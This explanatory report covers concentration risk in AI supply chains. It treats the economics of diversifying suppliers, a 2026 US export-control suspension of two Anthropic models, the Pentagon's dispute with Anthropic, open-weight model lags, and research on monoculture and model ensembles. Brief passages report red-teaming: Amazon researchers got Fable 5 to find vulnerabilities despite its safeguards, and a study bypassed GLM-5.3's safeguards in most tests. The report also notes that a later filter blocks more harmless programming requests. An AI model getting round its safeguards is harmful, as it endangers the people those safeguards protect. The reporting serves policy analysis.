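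The model treats disruptions as accidents whose likelihood no one can change. But a firm that depends on a hostile supplier also helps that supplier put pressure on the whole country, and neither the firm nor its rivals are charged for this. Grossman and colleagues cite a 1976 paper by Bhagwati and Srinivasan that comes closer to this problem, because it makes the risk of a trade embargo depend on how much a country trades. No single firm takes its effect on that risk into account, and a tariff can correct for this. German gas importers were in a similar position, since the price they paid Gazprom didn't include the harm to German foreign policy.

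Thakur-Weigold and Miroudot's *Promoting resilience and preparedness in supply chains* also distinguishes ordinary disruptions, which firms can handle, from extreme ones, where governments have a larger role. A deliberate cut-off by a foreign state is an extreme disruption.

### What the protection is worth

A country that splits from a hub is in effect buying insurance against being cut off. Suppose the split costs 2% of output every year, and a cut-off would cost 20% of one year's output. The split is then worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of a cut-off by more than ten percentage points (2 ÷ 20), or prevents about one cut-off per decade. The table shows how the break-even point varies with the cost of protection, including the 7% at the top of the IMF's range for a trade split.

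| Yearly cost of protection | If a cut-off costs 20% | If a cut-off costs 10% | If a cut-off costs 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of output | 35 points | 70 points | Never pays |
| 2% of output | 10 points | 20 points | 67 points |
| 0.2% of output | 1 point | 2 points | 7 points |

The bottom row assumes that a country diversifies only a few critical inputs, at a tenth of the cost of a full split. If a cut-off would cause a 20% loss, preventing one per century is enough to justify that cost. The last column uses the top of Moll and colleagues' forecast range for Germany. If losses of that size are typical, no realistic threat would justify a full split, but diversifying a few critical inputs could still be worthwhile for a country that expected a cut-off about every ten years.

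Protection may also make a cut-off less harmful without preventing it. If diversifying the critical inputs reduces the loss from 20% to 5% of output, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 1.3%. Once a country has taken this cheaper precaution, the case for splitting completely is much weaker. Splitting would cost another 1.8% of output each year to avoid the remaining 5% loss, which is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 36%.

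People usually mind one large loss more than many small ones that add up to the same amount, which makes protection more attractive than it looks in the simple sum. With a fairly strong aversion to risk (a coefficient of 3 in the standard formula), the first break-even point falls from ten percentage points to about seven.

A captor can also profit from a threat it never carries out. If a country gives up 1% of its output each year to keep its access, a split that ended those demands would recover half of its 2% cost. The split would then need to lower the chance of a cut-off by only five percentage points to break even. But the cheaper policy can also reduce such demands, because even a small rival supplier can remove much of a hub's leverage.

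The main difficulty with the cheaper policy is choosing the right inputs. As the OECD brief points out, the pandemic caused a shortage of face masks, but the next crisis may be quite different. A captor will also look for whatever its target has neglected. The 2025 OECD chapter acknowledges one such gap in its trade models, which leave out payment systems and dependence on particular currencies.

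## How is deployed AI being spread over several suppliers?

Most large companies that use AI now buy it from more than one developer. But many use each supplier for a different task, reach several models through one cloud company, or choose suppliers that are all under US jurisdiction. In June 2026 the US government restricted two models from the American developer Anthropic, which then switched both off for everyone. Fable 5, the one open to the public, stayed off for 19 days. Anthropic's older models and competitors' models kept running, so users could switch to those.

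### Who supplies the models

The most widely repeated figures come from the venture capital firm a16z, where Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in production (for real work rather than trials) and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models.

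In the same January survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an October opinion article in *Fortune* by an entrepreneur, gives the same two percentages, so it is probably not a second measurement.

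The survey has several weaknesses. a16z invests in OpenAI. An outside company recruited the executives from its own database, not at random, and chose only those whose companies were already deploying AI. The 81% also includes companies that were only testing a third family.

The login-software company Okta has broader data, from more than 20,000 organizations that use its software to sign employees in to other programs. In June 2026, most of them used more than one AI platform. Okta sells software for managing many such accounts, so it benefits when companies believe they need several. It also counts programs rather than models, so a company that uses both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot has two platforms even if OpenAI's models power both. But Okta leaves out models that companies reach through a cloud provider, so it misses some real diversity.

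The leading supplier differs between the two sources, partly because they measure different things. In Okta's data, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026, but Microsoft 365 still had more than twice as many accounts as Anthropic and over ten times as many monthly users.

Executives in the a16z survey expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those shares give about 0.35 on Hirschman's index, compared with 0.33 for three equal suppliers.

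This apparent diversity may not extend to individual tasks. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI led in chatbots and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. An earlier a16z survey, from 2025, found that companies bought from several developers mainly because different models suited different tasks, and less because they wanted to avoid depending on one developer. A bank that uses one supplier's model for customer service and another's for programming has two suppliers, but losing either one stops a whole department. The bank resembles the ten-user network with five users on each hub.

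### Why switching takes time

Switching time is how long a user needs to move work from one supplier to another. Sending a question to a different chatbot takes seconds, but moving a system that has run on one model for a year can take months, because its engineers have adjusted their instructions to that model, connected it to their databases and checked its answers against their own cases.

Work that AI agents do in many steps is harder to move to another supplier. If a job has 20 steps and the current model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes 82% of jobs without an error. A replacement that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish only 54% without an error until engineers adjusted the instructions.

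Wang and colleagues say that switching costs are rising, though they give no figure for the time or money involved. Messer argues that the software around a model makes it harder for customers to leave a supplier than the model itself does, and compares this software to databases. Any database can run the standard language SQL, but Oracle added its own extension, PL/SQL, and customers wrote decades of business rules in it. Leaving Oracle then meant rewriting those rules. A company that builds its agents with one developer's tools could find it just as hard to switch, even if a rival offers an equally good model at a lower price.

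### The layers under and around a model

AI users depend on more than the model, and a second supplier at one layer gives no protection at the others.

| Layer | Main suppliers | How a user can spread the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Choose services that run on different makers' chips |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Keep a second cloud account or some servers of its own |
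| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Chinese developers | Use several model families for the same task |
| Routing software | Commercial gateways, open-source programs | Keep a direct connection to each model as a bypass |
| Tools and data | Microsoft, GitHub, the model developers | Store instructions, records and test cases in open formats outside the supplier's product |

The choice of supplier is narrowest in chip manufacturing. The chip designers in the table compete with one another, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of their advanced chips.

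Many users also reach the models through cloud companies. These companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026).

### Five models on one cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell access to models from many developers through a single account. This makes it easy to try a different model, but the cloud company becomes the hub. It can suspend the account, and an outage can stop every model at once.

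Let c be the chance that the cloud is down at a given moment and m the chance that a particular model is down for reasons of its own. If those failures are independent, the chance that a user with n models on one cloud can reach none of them is

c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

The table uses invented but plausible values of 0.1% for c and 1% for m.

| Arrangement | Chance that nothing works | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
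| One model on one cloud | 1.1% | 96 |
| Two models on one cloud | 0.11% | 10 |
| Five models on one cloud | 0.10% | 9 |
| Two models, each on its own cloud | 0.012% | 1 |

Adding a second model on the same cloud makes service much more reliable, but adding three more does almost nothing, because the only failures left are those of the cloud itself. Moving one of the two models to another cloud helps far more than adding those three. This calculation covers only accidental failures. A cloud company could also deliberately cut a customer off at any time, however many models the customer had there.

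Spreading one model over several clouds protects customers against a cloud outage, but not against the developer withdrawing the model. Before June 12, customers could use Anthropic's Fable 5 directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When Anthropic withdrew the model, it disappeared from all of them.

### Methods of spreading use

A company can put a routing program between its own software and the models. The program puts each request in the format a developer expects, sends it, and tries another developer if no answer arrives. It can also pick a cheap model for easy requests and a strong one for hard ones. Wang and colleagues report that large companies have moved from fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data) to better instructions and routing. That should make it easier to switch developers, since fine-tuning ties the work to one model.

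The router is also a hub, because every request passes through it, it holds the passwords to every supplier, and it selects which model answers. It can also create legal duties. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies may need controls on any system that automatically sends requests to an export-controlled model, because use by a foreign employee can count as an export even inside the United States.

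A backup supplier is of little use if nobody has tested it. A company needs a working account, enough reserved capacity, and a set of real tasks that it regularly runs on the backup model. Sending the backup a small share of everyday work, perhaps 5%, reveals problems sooner than an annual drill would.

A company cannot fully ensure on its own that its backup suppliers will have enough capacity. If OpenAI, with 56% of spending in the a16z survey, became unavailable, the other developers would have to serve about 2.3 times their usual business to replace it. Customers with reserved capacity would probably still be served, while others might have to wait.

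Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission for each use. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a company already has on its own servers. A company that doesn't want to run servers can rent the same model from many competing hosts and switch between them with almost no adjustment. Running the model in-house needs chips and skilled staff, and the best closed models are usually more capable than the best open ones. In the a16z survey, the share of large companies that preferred closed models had risen steadily since 2024.

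Some governments support national AI models so that no foreign company or state controls access. Swiss universities released one, Apertus, in 2025 and opened its parameters, training data and methods to inspection. They trained it on a public supercomputer in Switzerland that uses Nvidia's chips, so even this unusually independent model relied on American hardware.

### Purchasing rules against lock-in

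Public buyers and financial regulators have begun to write some of these methods into their rules. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directs federal agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor. Their contracts should cover knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. The memorandum exempts national security systems, including those in which the Pentagon came to depend heavily on Anthropic.

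In finance, the worry is that many firms could fail together. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main risks of AI in a November 2024 report. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the three most common suppliers made up 44% of all the outside model providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. For cloud providers, the figure was 73%.

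The Bank of England expects banks to plan for a "stressed exit" from important suppliers, meaning an exit forced by the supplier's failure rather than chosen at the end of a contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, goes further. Before signing a contract for an important function, a financial firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already buys too much from that supplier. It must also document and test an exit plan.

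European regulators directly oversee the technology suppliers they consider critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

These rules require firms to prepare to leave a supplier, but not to keep a second one. The EU law mentions using several vendors only as an option. A good exit plan may be enough for slow problems, such as a price increase, but it helps much less if the supplier suddenly becomes unavailable.

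### The suspension of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Amazon's researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report reached the US government. Amazon had also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud. A customer who used Fable 5 through Amazon therefore depended on the company whose findings led to the model's removal.

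On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control directive to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

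Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly queried Fable 5, and it recorded the last answer shortly before 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived. Americans lost access too, although some accounts in Europe said that only non-American users were cut off.

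Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. In its own later tests, Anthropic found that eight other models could also produce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report, though it had an obvious interest in that result. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

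The government let some US organizations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day, with cloud platforms to follow, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use, to find and fix security risks, and to work on standards for later models. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless programming requests than before.

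Washington gained concessions from Anthropic and demanded nothing from the users. This case does not quite fit Clayton and colleagues' model, in which the party that loses access is the one that refused a demand. A French hospital or an Ohio software company could lose access to an AI model because of a dispute it had no part in. A second supplier would reduce its loss but do little to prevent the cut-off.

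### What users did, and what they lost

The programming site GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot assistant the same day and told customers that other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. Some developers moved their work to Opus 4.8 and decided not to rely on Fable 5 again until it had been stable for a while. Spiro (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, 2026) writes that customers of his software company, Cosmic, avoided the disruption that threatened anyone who had built directly on Fable 5. He is promoting his own product, so his account is more anecdote than evidence.

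No one seems to have published an estimate of what users lost. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic lists the suspension as a risk and warns that similar actions could follow, but news reports on the prospectus give no figure for lost sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning of "significant reputational harm". The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimated chance of Anthropic going public by May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to disclose a new kind of risk, not that customers would leave.

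In Okta's data, the share of companies with a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June. The suspension may have contributed, but companies were already adding suppliers before it.

The damage was probably small because few companies can have built anything important on Fable 5 in the three days it had been public. Switching was also easy, since the fallback came from the same developer, used the same account and behaved in much the same way. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have affected the 44% of large companies in the a16z survey that used them in production. Companies whose only backup was an older Claude model would have had nothing to switch to.

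### How Europe reacted

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but the Commission warned that measures taken in response should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

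On June 15 the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body in Paris, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note on the suspension. The council described the suspension as a further step toward making such cut-offs normal and called for greater and "open" European digital autonomy.

On June 3, nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a technology sovereignty package. It includes a new chips law, a strategy for open-source software and a system that sorts cloud and AI services into four levels of sovereignty, according to DigiconAsia. Public buyers could use these levels to demand more independence for a tax database than for a tourism website. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* compares the package to the measures Western countries had long discussed for reducing their dependence on Chinese technology, but with the United States as the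 target.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A few months before the suspension, the US government had itself tried to stop using one of its AI suppliers. Anthropic's contracts with the military prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused the day before.

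President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). MeriTalk reported that by April, defense contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere.

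Each side could say that it was resisting hub capture. The Pentagon could object that a private company was deciding what the military could do with software it had come to rely on, while Anthropic could object that the country's largest buyer was using its power to punish a supplier for its terms. The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation as unconstitutional retaliation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely.

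The episode also gives a rare measurement of how long it takes to switch suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts with four developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but much of its AI work ran on Claude. By mid-June, more than three months after the removal order, it said it had moved about two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune. An organization with far less money and no order from its leadership to switch might need longer.

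A contractor can lose access to a model because its most important customer forbids its use, even if the developer is willing to keep selling it. Anthropic has warned that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the dispute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Several suppliers under one government

Government restrictions also affected OpenAI's customers. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but opened it only to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). About 20 companies had access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release came on July 9.

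For several days, the public could use neither company's newest model. A European firm with contracts at both had two suppliers and two clouds, but both restrictions came from the same government. The firm could still use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which were only slightly older.

Hirschman's index of concentration is much higher when market shares are counted by country instead of by company. The expected shares for 2026 give an index of about 0.35 by company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American and their shares add up to 89%, so the index by country is at least 0.79. A federal order can affect all three at once, unlike an outage at one company.

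Adding a Chinese model would spread that risk, but Beijing is preparing its own controls. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

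The draft exempts technology already released as open source and promises simpler licensing for future releases. A foreign company that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can therefore keep running it, whatever either government decides later. But Beijing could delay the next version, or the company's own government could forbid the company to use it.

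## What is lost by not using the single best AI model?

A company that gives up the best AI model usually falls a few months behind. The leading closed models are often nearly equal, while open-weight models trail by about three to seven months on most measures. Each additional model also adds testing and security work. But if everyone uses the most accurate model, their decisions can become worse overall, and a mix of models sometimes gives better answers than a single model.

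### How far behind the other models are

Which closed model is best depends on the test. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what models can do. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them at 166, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5.5 first with 58 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro second with 55, while GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). A company could have used any of these models as a backup for another and lost little.

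A lead can also widen quickly. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 8 points above Gemini's October score. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on November 4.

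Most other measures give longer lags than Kimi's. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, and it has found the gap broadly unchanged since (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*).

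The gap may be larger on a company's own work than on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may tune their models to the public questions, or the questions may end up in the training data.

A few months' lag matters only for work that the older model can't do well. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes a tradeoff between the value of the most intelligent model and the large savings available once an open model can do a given task. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation. A company that uses AI to sort invoices may gain nothing from a better model and could save money by switching to a cheaper one. Kimi K3.1 Pro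 costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text.

The loss also depends on how much work goes to the weaker model. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, the main model finished 82% of jobs without an error and the replacement 54%. Sending the replacement 5% of the jobs, enough to keep testing it, would lower the overall rate to 80%. Splitting the jobs evenly would lower it to 68%.

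### What each further model costs

No one seems to have published good figures on what it costs to test, secure and connect another model. Much of the cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small user's budget. If each additional model cost $100,000 a year to maintain, that would be 1% of a $10 million AI budget but half of a $200,000 one.

Testing also has to be repeated whenever a developer releases a new version. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A company that used three developers' models, all updated at that pace, would have had nine versions to test. Writing good test cases is probably the hardest part, but the company can reuse them for every model.

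An additional model may also have weaker safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, published the study. If the result holds, a company that put GLM-5.3 in a public chatbot would need to add its own filters. The risk would be lower for an internal tool that only trusted staff could use.

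Every supplier that receives a company's data is another place where the data can leak. If each of three suppliers has a 1% yearly chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%. The company can limit the damage by giving each supplier only some of its tasks, but then it depends on a single supplier for each task.

### When a better shared ranking leads to worse hiring

Even without these drawbacks, the model that is best for each user may not be best for all of them together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

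Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 59.5% of the time. These figures come from the Mallows model, one of the paper's models, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. In this example, it does so by a factor of 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.15 for the shared one. The table shows the average value of the people hired.

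| Choice of ranking | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 62.1 | 62.1 | 124.1 |
| Firm 1 uses the shared ranking, firm 2 its own | 63.6 | 61.5 | 125.1 |
| Both firms use the shared ranking | 61.7 | 61.7 | 123.3 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does. If its rival uses its own ranking, switching raises a firm's average from 62.1 to 63.6. If its rival has already switched, switching too raises it from 61.5 to 61.7. So both firms switch, and each firm's average falls from 62.1 to 61.7.

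When both firms use the shared ranking instead of their own, the average value of the first hire rises from 71.4 to 73.3, but that of the second falls from 52.7 to 50. The firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, whereas an independent ranking would have given it a chance to correct the algorithm's mistakes.

The two firms' combined result is best when they use one ranking of each kind, but firm 2 would have to accept a slightly worse result to achieve this.

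In this example, the harm occurs only in a narrow range of accuracy. Both firms adopt the shared ranking once it puts the best candidate first about 59.3% of the time, and above about 60.5% they hire better by sharing it than by using their own rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a harmful range exists for any accuracy of the firms' own rankings, under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either must still be better on average than the second candidate on the same ranking. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking.

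The losses from sharing an algorithm are modest in the hiring examples. In one case with two firms, hiring is about 4% worse. In another case with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The losses can be much larger in theory, but under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing does no harm or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

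The argument also requires that users compete for the same thing. Two firms can't hire the same person, but they can both use the same AI model to fix bugs in their own software without interfering with each other. For such work, the argument gives no reason against everyone using the best system.

### Combining many systems into one

Raghavan later helped write a partial defense of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a single shared system can match or beat many separate ones if it combines their information. Such a system, which they call an ensemble, could for example give each candidate the average of the separate systems' scores.

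One simulation compared ways of hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1, and each algorithm's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms hired the best people when they used an ensemble that averaged the algorithms' estimates, and did almost as well when each used a separate algorithm. They did worst when they all relied on one ordinary algorithm. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. With ten algorithms, the typical error falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. Firms with separate algorithms have the same information in total, but each uses only its own part.

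Hedden and Raghavan also reject the common objection that a shared algorithm locks more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one, though they may be different people.

They take more seriously the worry that a shared system will stop exploring. If a good option does poorly at first, the system may never try it again. Suppose one system has a 20% chance of missing a good option this way. Four independent systems with the same chance would all miss it only 0.16% of the time. In their simulations, separate systems did identify the best option more often than one ordinary shared system. In repeated hiring, an ensemble got better results than separate systems and identified the best candidates about as well.

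These models make simplifying assumptions that favor both sides. They treat the separate algorithms' errors as independent, which makes diversity look more useful than it is, because real algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They also assume that there is one correct ranking of candidates and that everyone applies to every firm. The simulations leave out the work of building an ensemble, which in practice would require someone to collect every firm's information and run every firm's system. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that this may be infeasible.

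Combining different models can improve decisions without changing who controls the system. An ensemble of models from five developers gains accuracy from their diversity and depends less on any one developer, but it is still a hub because whoever runs it can cut off, watch or steer all its users. Users could avoid this by each running their own ensemble, though each would then have to pay for all the models in it.

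### When mixing models improves answers

Language models are easier to combine than hiring departments, because a program can send them all the same question. The 2024 paper *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* had several models propose answers and another model write a final answer from them. Proposals from different models consistently led to better results than repeated proposals from one.

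*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model beat combining answers from different models on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the different models varied in quality. Weaker models contribute mistakes as well as different ideas.

To see this tradeoff in a simple vote, suppose the best model answers 90% of questions correctly and votes with two other models, and all three make errors independently.

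| Accuracy of each of the other two models | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 85% | 95.2% |
| 75% | 90.0% |
| 65% | 83.2% |

In this example, adding two models to the vote improves accuracy if they are right more than 75% of the time and lowers it if they are right less often. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the added models must be right even more often to help.

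Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two different agents can match 16 identical ones. They tested three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven benchmarks, varying the models and the roles assigned to the agents, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician". The table shows how many agents each setup needed to match 16 identical ones when the agents voted.

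| Setup | Agents needed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no assigned roles | 16 | 65.3% |
| Same model, different roles | 8 | 65.4% |
| Different models, no assigned roles | 4 | 67.3% |
| Different models and different roles | 2 | 67.7% |

The headline comparison in the study by Yang and colleagues is between two different agents and sixteen identical ones. The two agents differed in their roles as well as their models. When only the models differed, it took four agents rather than two. The comparison also favors diversity because the result for identical agents is an average over three models. A user would normally choose the best of the three, and this comparison doesn't show that two different agents would beat sixteen copies of that model. Yang and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to larger models or to long tasks that involve tools.

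The benefit of giving agents different roles varied by task. With 16 voting agents, different roles raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but by only 2.4 points on school mathematics and 1.3 on medical questions. When two agents debated, different roles lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on WinoGrande and 5.5 on medical questions. Yang and colleagues recommend diversity mainly for multi-step reasoning and advise more caution for factual recall. They give WinoGrande as an example of factual recall, although it had the largest gain with 16 voting agents.

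Mixing models is most likely to help when they are similarly good and a problem can be solved in several ways, so that different lines of reasoning support a correct answer. It is most likely to hurt when one model is clearly better or when the answer is a fact that only one model gets right.

### When models learn from one another

Diversity may have a longer-term benefit, because AI models increasingly learn from text that other models generated. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output gets worse, a process called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, by Hodel and West (2025), tests whether several models can slow this process by learning from one another.

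The researchers started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training, each model wrote continuations of passages from its share of the text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it equally among the models and used it for the next round of training. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not trained on.

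A single model did best at the start because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average over all ten rounds. Sixteen started badly, since each had only a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. With a version of the model about three times as large, sixteen did best over the ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but hardly changed the best number of models.

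Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that closely matches what it has already learned. Another model's output is more likely to contain something new.

The experiment is far from today's AI industry. Its models had 124 million to 355 million parameters, shared the same developers and methods, and differed only in their training text. Real developers also filter their data and keep adding human writing, probably far more than 10%. Even if the effect is real, a company that chooses a weaker model for the sake of diversity gets worse performance today, while most of the benefit goes to whoever uses later models.

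## Do different AI models fail on different things?

Models from different developers often fail on the same things. When two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they pick the same wrong answer much more often than they would by guessing at random. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than you might expect given their separate ownership. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from similarity between the models and how much comes from the questions being hard.

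Correlated failure means that several systems fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. Engineers knew about it in ordinary software long before anyone measured it in AI models.

### Software monocultures

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that most of the world's computers shared the same weaknesses because they ran Microsoft Windows. The Slammer and Nimda worms had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the flaws they needed. Identical spare machines were no protection, because the worms could infect them too. The paper proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance for years published the paper, though it described the conclusions as the writers' own.

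Such a cap limits how many machines a single flaw can reach. It does little to protect a hospital that runs only Windows, just as the five users on hub A in the ten-user network gained little from the other five being on hub B.

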